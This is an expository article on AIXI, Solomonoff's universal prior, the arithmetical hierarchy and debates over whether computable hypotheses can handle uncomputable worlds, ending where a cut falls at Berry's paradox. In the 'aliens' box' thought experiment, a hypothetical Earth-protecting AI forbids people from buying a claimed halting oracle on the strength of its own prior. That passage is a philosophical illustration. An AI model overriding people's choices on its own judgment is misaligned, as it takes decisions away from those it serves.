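# AIXI, uncomputable environments and Chaitin's incompleteness theorem

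## Background: the universal agent and the meaning of "uncomputable"

AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal agent, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. It describes how an agent with unlimited computing power could act in a world it initially knows nothing about. The agent considers every program that could be producing its observations, gives shorter programs more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward under this weighting. Since the agent considers only programs, it is unclear how it would fare in a world that no program produces. Such a world might contain a device that answers questions no algorithm can answer, or a physical constant whose digits no algorithm can print. Researchers disagree about whether AIXI could represent such a world, learn in it or act well in it. Part of the disagreement concerns Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's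 incompleteness theorem, which limits what a formal theory can prove.

### Programs, halting and Ω

A Turing machine is Alan Turing's model of a computer. A head moves along an unlimited tape of cells and reads the symbol beneath it. A fixed table of rules then determines what the head writes, which internal state the machine enters and whether the head moves left or right. Turing machines can carry out any known algorithm. A universal Turing machine takes a description of any other Turing machine as part of its input and simulates that machine. Below, U is a fixed universal Turing machine, and a program is an input to U.

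The halting problem is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program eventually stops or runs forever. No program solves it. Suppose a program H did: given a program p and an input x, H always stops and correctly reports whether p stops on x. Then one could write a program D that takes a program p and runs H on p with p's own text as the input. D loops forever if H reports that p stops, and stops if H reports that p runs forever. When D is run on its own text, it does the opposite of what H reports, so H is wrong about D, which contradicts the assumption that H is always correct. Textbooks credit this result to Turing, and *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (2024) collects many passages that do so and examines whether the credit is accurate. A halting oracle is an imaginary device that correctly determines, for every program, whether it ever stops.

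The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes U print x and stop. Programs are self-delimiting: no program is the beginning of another, so U can detect where its program ends. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it. Most strings have no program much shorter than themselves. Fewer than 2^(n−k) programs are shorter than n − k bits, and each prints at most one string, so fewer than one in 2^k of the strings of length n has a program more than k bits shorter than itself. For k = 10, that is fewer than one string in a thousand.

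No program computes K. One can run all programs in parallel and note the length of the shortest that has printed x so far, and this estimate falls towards K(x). But a shorter program may still be running, and ruling out that it will eventually print x would require solving the halting problem. K also depends on the choice of U. Switching from one universal machine to another changes every complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that makes one machine imitate the other. But Sterkenburg (2026) points out in *Solomonoff Induction* that, for a given string, choosing the two machines suitably can make the difference arbitrarily large.

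Chaitin's halting probability Ω is the chance that U stops when the bits of its program come from coin flips:

Ω = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over all programs p that stop,

where ℓ(p) is the length of p. If a toy machine stopped on exactly two programs, 0 and 110, its halting probability would be 1/2 + 1/8 = 0.625. For a universal machine the sum has infinitely many terms, and its value differs from one machine to the next, so that Ω is strictly speaking a family of numbers, as *Aspects of Chaitin's Omega* (2017) stresses. A program can approach Ω from below by adding 2^(−ℓ(p)) to a running total whenever some p stops. No program can say how close the total has come.

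Tadaki (2009), in *Chaitin Ω numbers and halting problems*, credits Chaitin's 1975 paper with the discovery that the first n binary digits of Ω determine which programs of up to n bits halt. To find out which ones do, one keeps the running total until it reaches the number given by those n digits. Any program of at most n bits that is still running then will run forever, because halting would add at least 2^(−n) to the total and carry it past Ω. There are 2^(n+1) − 1 strings of up to n bits, so the first ten digits of Ω settle 2,047 cases. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) uses the same count for the same purpose.

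### The universal prior

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed to use programs for prediction. For this purpose U works a little differently: it reads its input bit by bit, writes its output symbol by symbol, never takes a symbol back, and need never stop. Feed it coin flips. The universal prior M(x) is the probability that the output begins with the string x:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over the minimal programs p for which U's output begins with x.

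A minimal program consists of only the bits that U has read by the time it writes the last symbol of x. The predicted probability that the symbol a follows the string x is M(a | x) = M(xa)/M(x). The sum excludes programs whose output conflicts with the data. Among the remaining programs, one that is ten bits shorter than another has 1,024 times the weight.

M is a semimeasure, a slightly weaker notion than a probability distribution. Some programs print x and then nothing more, because they either halt or run forever without further output. They contribute to M(x) but not to M(x0) or M(x1), so M(x0) + M(x1) is less than M(x). Formally, a semimeasure ν gives the empty string a value of at most 1 and satisfies ν(x) ≥ Σ ν(xa), where the sum is over all possible next symbols a. If equality holds throughout, ν is a measure, an ordinary probability distribution over endless sequences. For example,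 if M(x) = 0.010, M(x0) = 0.006 and M(x1) = 0.002, then M predicts 0 with probability 0.6 and 1 with probability 0.2. The remaining 0.2 comes from programs that print nothing after x.

Solomonoff's repair is to rescale at every step. Normalised M gives the empty string the value 1, and after that

M_norm(xa) = M_norm(x) · M(xa) / Σ M(xb), with the sum over all possible next symbols b.

In the example, the predictions become 0.75 and 0.25, in the same ratio as before. Normalised M is never smaller than M, so M's guarantees as a predictor also hold for it. However, it is less computable than M, as the ladder below shows.

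No algorithm can determine which programs will stop producing output, as Wyeth and Hutter (2025) explain in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, so any list of all the hypotheses must include the defective ones. The meaning of the lost probability is unsettled. Some writers interpret it as the chance that the sequence ends, which for an agent would be a chance of death. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument for equating the two and think it is as natural to interpret the lost probability as ignorance about what comes next. Sterkenburg regards semimeasures as mainly a formal necessity.

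The necessity follows from an argument that Hilary Putnam made in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's programme for a logic of induction. Given any computable predictor, one can build a sequence that defeats it by computing its probabilities at each step and writing down a symbol to which it gives at most one half. The sequence is computable, since this procedure produces it, but the predictor never learns it. Hence no computable predictor succeeds on all computable sequences. An average over all computable measures is not itself computable, so it lies outside the class it averages over. Levin avoided this problem in the early 1970s by widening the class to the lower semicomputable semimeasures, whose values a program can approach from below with estimates that never decrease. A program can list all of these, and their weighted average is also lower semicomputable, so the class contains its own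 mixture, which equals M up to a constant factor.

From this second description of M its central property follows at once. Write M as Σ 2^(−K(ν))·ν(x), where the sum runs over all lower semicomputable semimeasures and K(ν) is the length of the shortest program that approximates ν from below. Every term is non-negative, so dropping all but one of them gives

M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(x) for every string x and every lower semicomputable ν.

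This property is called dominance. Taking logarithms turns it into a bound on log-loss, which is −log₂ of the probability that a predictor gave to what happened. The total log-loss of M on any string exceeds that of ν by at most K(ν) bits, however long the string is. The derivation doesn't depend on where the string came from, so if a hypothesis with a 500-bit program predicts the data well, M's total log-loss is at most 500 bits higher than that of the hypothesis, even if the hypothesis is false.

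Solomonoff's convergence theorem of 1978 adds an assumption about the source and gets a stronger conclusion. Hutter (2005), in *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence*, states it for sequences of zeros and ones. If the data come from a computable measure μ, then

Σ_t E[(M(0 | x_<t) − μ(0 | x_<t))²] ≤ ½ ln 2 · K(μ) + a constant,

where x_<t is the data before time t and E is the average over sequences that μ generates. An infinite sum of squared errors can be finite only if the errors shrink to nothing, so with probability one M's predictions approach the true probabilities. The bound is also rather strong in numbers. For a source with a 1,000-bit program it comes to about 347, constant aside, which means that M's prediction can be off by more than 0.1 on an expected 34,700 occasions at most, in an endless sequence.

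The proof is short when the source is a single deterministic computable sequence. For every number a between 0 and 1, (1 − a)² is at most −½ ln a. If a is the probability that M gives to the symbol that actually comes next, summing this inequality over all times shows that M's total squared error is at most −½ ln M of the whole sequence. Any program p for that sequence contributes 2^(−ℓ(p)) to M, so the total is at most ½ ln 2 · ℓ(p). For a sequence with a 100-bit program, the total squared error is therefore at most about 35.

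The theorem covers only computable sources. Its bound contains K(μ), the length of the shortest program for the law μ, which is undefined if no program computes μ or approximates it from below. The theorem then gives no guarantee, but this does not prove that M fails. Sterkenburg treats the restriction as a real assumption about the world, like those behind other methods of learning, and cites the statistician Mark Schervish's remark that nature, as far as he knows, is not subject to the computability limits that statisticians face.

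### From prediction to action

AIXI puts an agent in front of this predictor. At each time t the agent takes an action a_t and the environment returns a percept e_t, which consists of an observation and a reward r_t between 0 and 1. An environment ν is now a rule that gives probabilities to sequences of percepts for each sequence of actions, written ν(e_1…e_t ‖ a_1…a_t). The rule must be chronological: a percept may depend on what the agent has done so far but not on what it will do later. AIXI's beliefs are the mixture

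ξ(e_1…e_t ‖ a_1…a_t) = Σ w(ν) · ν(e_1…e_t ‖ a_1…a_t), with weights w(ν) proportional to 2^(−K(ν)).

*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) also gives a form of ξ that looks more like Solomonoff's. Up to a constant factor, ξ is the sum of 2^(−ℓ(p)) over all programs p that output the given percepts in response to the given actions, on a machine that reads each action before it writes the next percept.

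To choose an action the agent looks ahead through everything that could happen. Let h be the history up to now. Its value V(h) is the largest discounted sum of future rewards that the agent can expect, and it obeys the equation

V(h) = max over a of Σ_e ξ(e | h, a) · [γ_t r + V(hae)],

where r is the reward in the percept e, hae is the history after the action and the percept, and γ_t is a discount factor that makes the total finite. AIXI takes an action a that attains the maximum. Since ξ is a semimeasure, the probabilities of the next percept may add up to less than one. The missing part contributes nothing to the sum, exactly as if the agent received zero reward from then on.

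A small example shows how the weights and rewards combine. Suppose that two deterministic environments fit the history, with programs of 10 and 13 bits, and that AIXI has only one action left to take. The weights have a ratio of 8 to 1, so AIXI assigns the environments probabilities of 8/9 and 1/9. In the simpler environment, "left" earns a reward of 0.1 and "right" earns nothing. In the other, "left" earns nothing and "right" earns 1. The expected reward is about 0.089 for "left" and 0.111 for "right", so AIXI goes right. The environment that favours "right" is eight times less probable, but the reward it offers is ten times larger.

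*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes AIXI as optimal in the sense that no other agent gets more reward on average, when the average uses AIXI's own prior. It adds that AIXI does not get the most reward in every environment.

Genewein and colleagues describe the class of environments in that average as all computable ones, and add in a note that the exact notion is more nuanced. The usual phrase "computable hypotheses" is loose, because AIXI's hypotheses are formally the lower semicomputable chronological semimeasures, a larger class than the computable environments. It contains, for example, an environment that takes a program from the agent, runs it, and sends the percept "it stopped" when the program stops. If the program never stops, no further percept arrives. No algorithm can compute the probability that the percept will come, since that would solve the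 halting problem, but an algorithm can approximate it from below by running the program, starting with an estimate of 0 and changing it to 1 if the program stops.

The only environments that AIXI's class adds to the computable ones are those that may go silent. If a lower semicomputable environment never goes silent, then for any actions the probabilities of all percept sequences of a given length add up to one, so the probability of one sequence is one minus the probabilities of all the others. A program that approximates all of these probabilities from below therefore also gets upper bounds, and it can stop when the bounds are close enough together. Hutter uses this argument to show that every lower semicomputable measure is computable. The class therefore includes an environment that reports "it stopped" when a program halts, but not one that also reports "it will never stop", correctly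 and in every such case. That environment would be a full halting oracle that never goes silent, so it would have to be computable, which a halting oracle is not.

### A ladder of computability

"Uncomputable" covers many degrees of difficulty, which logicians rank in the arithmetical hierarchy. A function is computable if a program can calculate its value to any required precision and then stop. It is lower semicomputable if a program can produce estimates that never decrease and that converge to the value, without showing when they are close. It is limit-computable if a program can produce estimates that converge to the value but may rise and fall along the way. Such a program is an anytime algorithm, which means a user can interrupt it at any point and take its current answer, but without knowing how accurate that answer is. Beyond this level, no ordinary program can converge to the right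 value, and some form of halting oracle is necessary. A program with a halting oracle could compute every limit-computable function and could produce estimates that converge to the values of functions one level higher.

In *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2017) worked out where the universal prior and AIXI fall in the arithmetical hierarchy. The table lists the main results, with the standard logical symbol for each level.

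| Level | What a program can do | What stands there |
|---|---|---|
| Computable (Δ₁) | Reach any precision and stop | Near-optimal action in a known computable environment that never ends |
| Lower semicomputable (Σ₁) | Approach from below | M(x); AIXI's mixture ξ; Ω |
| Limit-computable (Δ₂) | Settle on the value eventually | M's conditional predictions; normalised M; near-optimal AIXI |
| Limit-computable with a halting oracle (Δ₃) | Nothing, without the oracle | Upper bound for exact AIXI; predictions from a version of M without the silent programs |

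M is closer to being computable than the predictions made with it. A prediction is a quotient, M(xa)/M(x). A program can approximate both parts from below, but raising the estimate of the denominator lowers the quotient, so the estimates of the prediction can move either way. Leike and Hutter show, with a proof due to Sterkenburg, that no other method can approximate M's conditional predictions from below. Suppose a program could. Then we could build a sequence by writing ones until the program establishes that M gives the next 1 a probability above one half, writing a 0 at that point, and repeating this forever. Each run of ones must end, because an unbroken run would be a computable continuation and M would learn it. The resulting sequence is computable, yet M gives each of its infinitely many 0s a probability below one half, which contradicts the convergence theorem.

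Limit-computability is of little help to a forecaster who must make a prediction by a deadline. As Sterkenburg observes, a forecaster who uses a limit-computable method must decide at some point to go with the current estimate. If a program can make that decision, the whole procedure is computable, and by Putnam's argument it fails on some computable sequence. Otherwise, the forecaster could not have carried out the method.

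Normalised M is also limit-computable, both as a whole and in its predictions. So although rescaling M makes it no longer lower semicomputable, it doesn't make the predictions harder to compute. Leike and Hutter show that removing the silent programs altogether gives a prior that, for some universal machines, is not even limit-computable, so no anytime algorithm exists for it.

AIXI acts as well as predicts, and it is uncomputable for every choice of universal machine. Leike and Hutter's proof resembles Putnam's. If AIXI's behaviour were computable, so would be an environment that simulates AIXI and gives no reward as long as the agent does what AIXI would do, but gives full reward forever after the first departure. This environment would have some positive weight w in AIXI's mixture because it is computable. As AIXI acts in it, its estimate of its own future reward converges to the true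 value, zero. Yet AIXI must value a departure at w or more at every point, since the environment is consistent with everything that has happened and would give full reward after a departure. Eventually AIXI would value a departure more than the action it takes, which contradicts its definition as the agent that takes the action it values most.

How uncomputable AIXI is depends on two details. One is how it handles ties. If two actions have exactly the same value, the agent can take either, but establishing that the values are equal is harder than finding the larger of two unequal values. An agent that only has to come within some small ε of the best value avoids this difficulty, and this near-optimal AIXI is limit-computable. For the exact agent, Leike and Hutter prove only the upper bound in the table and that, on some universal machines, it has to solve problems as hard as the halting problem.

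The other detail is how the definition treats environments that end. The equation for V above counts every reward the agent receives, whereas Hutter's original "iterative" definition counts rewards only in histories that go on forever. Leike and Hutter illustrate the difference with an environment in which one action gives a reward of 1 and ends everything, while the other gives a tiny reward and lets the world continue without further reward. An agent using the original definition chooses the tiny reward, even though the other action has the higher expected reward. The iterative version is also harder to compute: on some universal machines, even its near-optimal form is not limit-computable. The paper's abstract states that AIXI is not limit-computable, but the proof is for this iterative version. The bounds leave the question open for the version that counts every reward, so Wyeth and Hutter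 say only that exact AIXI may be as hard as the Δ₃ level.

The mixture ξ is therefore one of AIXI's own hypotheses, but the agent that plans with ξ is not computable and cannot form part of any environment in the class. Meulemans and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that AIXI cannot represent a world that contains other AIXI agents. This limitation is one motive for enlarging the class.

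### Senses of "uncomputable environment"

When outcomes are random but a program can compute their probabilities, as with a fair coin, the law is computable even though the sequence of outcomes is almost certainly not. AIXI's class then contains the true hypothesis, often with a short program. The law is uncomputable, and outside the class, when it contains an uncomputable constant (a coin that lands heads with probability Ω), when it needs a halting oracle to determine what happens next, or when the world contains AIXI. An agent could still learn more in some of these cases than in others. According to Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), M may converge to the truth even on some uncomputable laws.

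## The case that computable hypotheses are enough

One defence of AIXI's hypotheses starts from the computability limits that statisticians face, though nature, as Schervish remarked, may not be bound by them. If people can only use forecasting methods that a program can carry out, then a predictor that does as well as any of those methods is as good as anything they could use, whatever the world is like.

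Dai (2009), in *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution*, opened a mailing-list discussion by complaining that Solomonoff's prior assumes a computable universe for no good reason. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, replied that the prior makes no such assumption. He said it is meant to do at least as well as any computable probability distribution over the universe. A person may reason about systems that no program can simulate, but if a program could carry out that reasoning, the prior's hypotheses already include it.

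The reply depends on a distinction between two versions of the Church–Turing thesis. In the original version, a Turing machine can work out anything a person can work out by following fixed rules. In the physical version, every physical process is computable. Yudkowsky's argument needs only the original version, but *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007) relies on the physical one, since it sets uncomputable environments aside on the ground that finding one would overturn the thesis.

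### Hypotheses as methods of reasoning

On this view, each term in the mixture M is a forecaster, and its weight is how much its forecast counts in M's prediction, which is a weighted average. After each observation, M multiplies every forecaster's weight by the probability that forecaster gave to what happened, then rescales the weights to sum to one. Suppose two forecasters have equal weight and give rain probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5. The average is 0.7. If it rains, the weights change from 1:1 to 9:5, or about 0.64 and 0.36. This is ordinary Bayesian updating, but it does not require either forecaster to be right or to describe how weather comes about.

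Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, also apply the computability requirement to the forecaster. They derive Solomonoff's method from four requirements on behaviour, one of which is that anyone who predicts how a sequence will continue must supply a program that produces the prediction. They still assume that a program generates the sequence, so the derivation alone does not cover an uncomputable world. Defending computable hypotheses in such a world requires a guarantee that holds for all data.

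### The guarantee on every sequence

The log-loss bound that follows from dominance is such a guarantee. If L_ν(x) = −log₂ ν(x) is the total log-loss of a computable predictor ν on a string x, then

L_M(x) − L_ν(x) = log₂ (ν(x)/M(x)) ≤ K(ν).

Unlike Solomonoff's convergence theorem, this bound does not assume that the data come from a computable source. It holds for each individual string, including strings that an adversary picks with full knowledge of M.

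A second derivation shows how M can handle data that no program generates. Arithmetic coding uses ν to compress x into about −log₂ ν(x) bits, with fewer bits for symbols that ν makes more probable. A program that consists of ν, a decoder and the compressed data prints x. Its length is roughly K(ν) + L_ν(x), so it contributes about 2^−(K(ν) + L_ν(x)) to M(x). An uncomputable sequence has no finite program, but each finite prefix of it has a program of this kind, which gets longer as improbable symbols accumulate.

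Suppose a rival predictor has a 1,000-bit program and a total log-loss of 600,000 bits over a million yes-or-no observations. M's total loss is then at most 601,000 bits. Per observation, the rival loses 0.6 bits on average and M at most 0.601, whereas giving every outcome a probability of one half loses exactly 1 bit. If M's extra 1,000 bits of loss were spread evenly, M would give the actual outcome about 0.6995 whenever the rival gave it 0.7. The extra loss could also come all at once. If the rival had instead given probability 1 to every outcome that occurred, M could have given the actual outcome a probability of one half or less at most 1,000 times. The guarantee is uninformative over the first 1,000 observations, because giving every outcome a probability of one half would lose only 1,000 bits in total.

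The guarantee can be useful even outside AIXI's class, for example when a coin has an uncomputable bias. Laplace's rule is a computable predictor that, after h heads in n tosses, gives heads a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2). It assigns each sequence of n tosses with h heads a probability of 1/((n + 1)·C), where C is the number of such sequences. A coin of known bias gives all C sequences the same probability, which is therefore at most 1/C. The log loss of Laplace's rule can thus exceed that of a forecaster who knows the bias exactly by at most log₂(n + 1) bits, or about 20 bits after a million tosses. M's log loss can exceed that forecaster's by at most these 20 bits plus the length of a program for Laplace's rule. *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* (Hutter, 2006) proves more generally that, apart from an additive constant, M is at least as good as any computable mixture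 over a continuous family of laws, even if the true law is uncomputable.

Sterkenburg objects that the argument rules out its own conclusion. If only computable predictors count as possible methods, then M does not count, because it is uncomputable. A defender can answer that smaller mixtures have the same guarantee. A mixture of 1,000 computable predictors with equal weights is itself computable, and on every sequence it stays within log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, of the best of them. M is an ideal version of such a mixture and can serve as a standard of comparison even though no one can run it. Sterkenburg doubts that this standard offers much guidance, because any computable method is an approximation to M under some choice of universal machine and time limit. He is right that the guarantee does not tell anyone which predictor to build, but the defence uses it to show that a computable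 reasoner in an uncomputable world has no lasting advantage over M in log-loss.

### Rivals that no program computes

The guarantee is relative. M keeps up with the best computable predictor, but all computable predictors may do badly. On a typical sequence of fair coin flips, every computable predictor loses at least about one bit per observation in the long run, and so does M. Sterkenburg compares the position to that of the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who gave up on proving that induction works and tried to show instead that it succeeds if any method does. Even this claim is slightly too strong for M, because a predictor in the mixture may converge to the right forecasts on some sequence while the mixture's forecasts do not. Sterkenburg therefore settles for a guarantee about total log-loss. Yudkowsky also relied on log-loss in his exchange with Dai, whose counterexample was for a game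 scored by the number of wrong guesses.

The additive constant can also be large. A weather service's software might run to a billion bits, and a guarantee of staying within a billion bits of it says nothing about the next million forecasts. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, deal with this by giving the universal predictor access to background information q, which could be a snapshot of the internet. If q contains the weather software, a short command is enough to run it. Their theorem replaces the length of the rival's program p with the information that p contains about the data x:

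MI(p : x) = log₂ (M_pq(x) / M_q(x)),

where M_q is the universal prior for a machine that can read q, and M_pq is the prior for a machine that can read both p and q. Up to a constant, the total log-loss of M_q exceeds the rival's by at most MI(p : x). A rival program with an endless supply of random bits is infinitely long, but if neither the program nor the bits are tailored to the data, MI stays small. A program that contains next year's sporting results has a real advantage in predicting them, and Ebtekar and colleagues show that no small program can create such information.

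Because p may be infinitely long, the theorem also covers uncomputable rivals. If p contains the digits of an uncomputable constant and the data are those same digits, the rival can gain about one bit per observation for ever. This matters only if someone could obtain such a p. Dai accepted that a computable human could not beat Solomonoff's prior at prediction, but asked about a human who augments himself with a device that uses uncomputable physics. The defence still works if AIXI receives the device's answers as observations, because a computable method that uses those answers is one of its hypotheses. If only the human can see the answers, he can outdo AIXI by up to a million bits in a million yes-or-no observations. Dai suggested that an agent might build such a device for itself and become, in effect, a larger agent with an uncomputable prior.

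The defence also assumes that human reasoning is computable. The original Church–Turing thesis makes this very plausible for methods that one person can write down and another can follow, but the case is harder to make for hunches. A program could contain a table of every forecast a person makes, since a finite memory and a finite life allow only finitely many, but this doesn't help because K(ν) then includes the length of the table. A table for a million yes-or-no observations may take a million bits, and coin flipping already stays within a million bits of any rival. Appealing to the computability of the known laws of physics doesn't settle the matter either. Someone who has supposed, for the sake of argument, that the world is uncomputable can't assume that the brain, which is part of the world, is computable.

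A better reply is to treat the hunches as data. If AIXI can observe a person's hunches, its hypotheses include every computable rule for deciding how much to trust them.

### A formal theory as a hypothesis

Besides forecasting, people can suppose that the world is uncomputable and work out what would follow, and it is not obvious that a program can do the same. Although no program can output the whole of an uncomputable world, a program can list the theorems of a formal theory about one.

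A hypothetical lamp shines green or red each second. A fixed list contains every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, and the nth colour is green exactly if the nth equation has a solution in whole numbers. The lamp shines green for x² + y² = 25, because 3 and 4 are a solution, and red for x² = 3, which has no whole-number solution. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no algorithm decides this question for all equations, so no program can print all the lamp's colours, just as no program can answer all halting questions. A mathematician who suspected the lamp's rule could still write it down as an axiom, add the usual axioms of set theory, and derive many of the colours.

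A predictor can use this theory by checking the first 2^n candidate proofs at second n. If one of them proves what the next colour is, the predictor gives that colour a probability of 0.99. Otherwise it gives each colour one half. Every step finishes, so the predictor is computable, and M's mixture contains it. A correct forecast at 0.99 adds 0.0145 bits of log loss, whereas a coin-flip forecast adds 1 bit. If the predictor's program is 1,000 bits long, its lower loss offsets that length after about 1,015 correctly derived colours. A wrong forecast adds 6.6 bits and divides the program's weight, relative to coin flipping, by 50. The observations can therefore support or undermine the theory through its testable consequences, much as they would for the mathematician.

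Abram Demski, another participant in Dai's discussion, suggested an analogy with first-order logic, the standard formal language of mathematics. A theory in this language can be about uncomputable things, although a computer can check its proofs. Dai asked what would then correspond to the universal prior, and proposed the set of all truths that computable minds can prove. Demski answered that this set would contain every truth that a finite sentence can state, because for each truth there is a computable logic that has it as an axiom. The difficulty is knowing which axioms are true. The same difficulty arises for M with the colours that the theory leaves open. Its mixture contains programs with the right colours built in, but also programs with every possible wrong set, and each built-in colour makes a program about one bit longer. These programs therefore do not help M predict the open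 colours.

The theory also gives no forecast for the open colours, so the predictor above has to use coin flips for them. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, calls a model incomplete if, like this one, it specifies some features of the data and leaves the rest unresolved. The log-loss guarantee applies to the theory and the coin flips together, so it limits only M's total deficit. M might still do worse than the theory on the provable colours if it did better than coin flips on the others. Kusum cites a proof that plain M can fail to learn even that every second bit repeats the one before, when the remaining bits are uncomputable, and that normalised M learns all computable patterns of this kind.

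Even if M learns all the provable colours, the lamp's true rule is not among its hypotheses. As a description of the lamp, the theory-based predictor describes a different device, which searches for a proof and flips a coin if it finds none. The mathematician believes that the equations determine the open colours. Someone who believed in the proof-searching device instead could make exactly the same forecasts, and M cannot give the two beliefs different probabilities because it weighs only forecasts. No term in the sum corresponds to "the world is uncomputable", so no observation can give that claim a positive weight.

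### Forecasts without beliefs

Defenders can reply that one of M's programs may well contain the statement "the world is uncomputable" as an axiom, just as a mathematician's notes can. Whether the program then represents the world as uncomputable is a question about instrumentalism, the view that theories are tools for predicting observations and need not truly describe what exists.

Sunehag and Hutter distinguish identifying an explanation from predicting data. When the penalty for an error depends on which program the forecaster chose, the forecaster is trying to identify an explanation. If the penalty depends only on the predicted bits, as it does in Solomonoff's method, the program merely represents a prediction and is, in their words, "not really a hypothesis".

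A program's instructions seldom settle how to interpret it as a description of the world. A program that predicts a planet's motion with numbers rounded to 50 digits could represent a universe in which positions really have 50 digits, or it could be a convenient approximation to a universe with continuous space. A program that generates pseudo-random numbers could represent hidden order or stand in for real chance. Scientists also calculate with rounded numbers, but they can explain which features of a calculation they take seriously. M's mixture includes such an explanation only if it affects the forecasts.

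How much this matters depends on what the predictor is for. Many beliefs about unobserved things have consequences for possible observations. If there is a planet behind the Sun, for example, a spacecraft sent there could photograph it. AIXI's mixture assigns probabilities to percepts for every sequence of actions, including those that launch the spacecraft. Rewards are part of AIXI's percepts, so two hypotheses that agree on all these probabilities also agree on its rewards, and AIXI loses nothing by failing to distinguish them. An agent that cared about something it would never observe, such as the welfare of people beyond its reach, would need to know which hypothesis was true, and it could not learn that from M's forecasts.

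## The case that ruling out uncomputable worlds is a defect

Wei Dai, Yudkowsky's opponent in the 2009 discussion, thinks it matters what a reasoner can believe, not only how well it forecasts. He had objected since 2005 that the universal prior does not allow the belief that the world is uncomputable. He first used a story to make this point, and later gave two general arguments that every prior has a similar gap.

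### The aliens' box

In *is induction unformalizable?*, Dai (2005) imagines aliens who contact Earth and report that some physical laws are uncomputable. They sell sealed black boxes that they claim are halting oracles, able to answer one question an hour, and they give Earth a free sample. The best scientists test the sample in every way they can think of and find nothing wrong with it. Many people want to buy a box, but an AI meant to protect Earth from interstellar fraud forbids the sale. The AI reasons with the universal prior, which gives halting oracles zero probability, so it concludes that the sample has answered every question correctly by chance.

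Dai argues that the universal prior does not fully capture what we mean by induction, because some evidence would persuade people that uncomputable things exist. The principle behind the story is that no claim we can make sense of should start with a probability of zero. Bayesian updating multiplies the prior probability by some factor, so a prior of zero stays at zero. Evidence can raise even a tiny positive prior. Suppose the scientists give the aliens' claim a prior of 2^(−100), can check every answer, and consider only one alternative, that the box is guessing. Each correct answer then doubles the odds in the aliens' favour. After 100 correct answers, which take about four days, the odds are even. After five days they are about a million to one.

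Statisticians call the advice against zero priors Cromwell's rule. The rule allows a zero prior for logical impossibilities, but Dai stressed in a later message to the mailing list that whether such a box exists is an empirical question, unlike a problem in pure mathematics.

The AI's verdict exaggerates what M would forecast about the box. M gives every finite run of answers a positive probability, which falls to zero only in the limit. The probability of a particular sequence stays above some positive number only if a program prints the sequence, and no program prints the answers to all halting questions. A commenter on a later post of Dai's replied that this is normal, because the probability of any particular sequence of coin flips also shrinks towards zero. But M's mixture contains the law behind the flips, the fair coin, as a hypothesis that gains weight if the flips show no pattern.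 It has no corresponding hypothesis for a box that is right about every program.

A more powerful prior would still rule out some devices. If the AI's hypotheses were programs that can consult a halting oracle, the aliens' box would have a positive probability. But none of these programs can solve the halting problem for programs of their own kind, by the same argument that shows no ordinary program can solve the ordinary halting problem. A box that solved this harder problem would therefore have a probability of zero. Dai concluded that the same happens with any type of computer, and that even the prior he had proposed, over descriptions in set theory, leaves some devices out.

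Marchal (2005), in *Re: is induction unformalizable?*, quotes a narrower diagnosis by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who held that the story reveals a flaw in using algorithmic information theory to formalise induction but does not show that induction is impossible to formalise. Goertzel preferred systems in which terms get their meaning from the system's own experience, such as Pei Wang's theory of AI, NARS. The story concerns only one prior, so it can't rule out formalising induction in another way.

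### A device that decides truth

Dai (2012), in *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, bases a more general argument on Alfred Tarski's theorem that a language that can express arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences. To see why, suppose such a language L could. Number all formulas of L that have one blank, and let F_n(m) be the sentence we get by writing the number m in the blank of the nth formula. Then "F_n(n) is not true", with n as the blank, is one of these formulas, say number k. Writing k in its blank gives the sentence F_k(k), which is true exactly if F_k(k) is not true, a contradiction.

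A prior could use descriptions in L as its hypotheses and give shorter ones more weight. If aliens arrived with a device that they said lit up for every true sentence of L and for no others, describing that device in L would require a formula that holds for the number of a sentence exactly if the device lights up for that sentence. The formula would define truth in L, which no formula of L can do. The device therefore has no description in L, and the prior gives the aliens' claim a probability of zero. Dai thinks a person would give it a small positive probability. His example of L is second-order logic, which others had suggested as the basis for an improved prior. It can express statements about arbitrary sets of objects as well as about single objects.

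One commenter replied that the device is impossible, which would make zero the correct probability. If a device in the universe could decide every question about the universe, we could ask it, "Will you answer 'no' to this question?" Either answer would be wrong. This rules out a device that answers every question correctly, including questions about itself. But Dai pointed out that his device decides only the sentences of L. No formula of L describes the device's answers, so L cannot express the question.

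The halting box avoids contradiction in the same way. The proof that no program solves the halting problem depends on a program that runs the supposed solver and contradicts it, but an ordinary program cannot run the aliens' box. A program with a connection to the box could do the opposite of what the box predicts, but the aliens claim only that the box is right about ordinary programs.

The commenter then looked for a substitute that second-order logic could describe. Given a set theory ST, the substitute approves every sentence that holds in all sets, where each set is treated as a small universe. Dai offered the sentence "the axioms of ST are not all true" as a counterexample. He took ST to describe the collection of all sets, which is too large to be a set. If the axioms hold in no set, the sentence holds in every set and the substitute approves it, whereas Dai's device rejects it. The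 commenter objected that the axioms of some set theories hold in some sets, so the answer depends on which universe of sets the device is about. They did not settle the point, but it concerns only the substitute, and Tarski's theorem still rules out an exact description of the original device.

### Berry's paradox

The phrase "the smallest whole number not nameable in fewer than twelve words" has eleven words, so it seems to name a number that has no name that short. This is a form of Berry's paradox, which Dai turned into an argument about priors in 2009.

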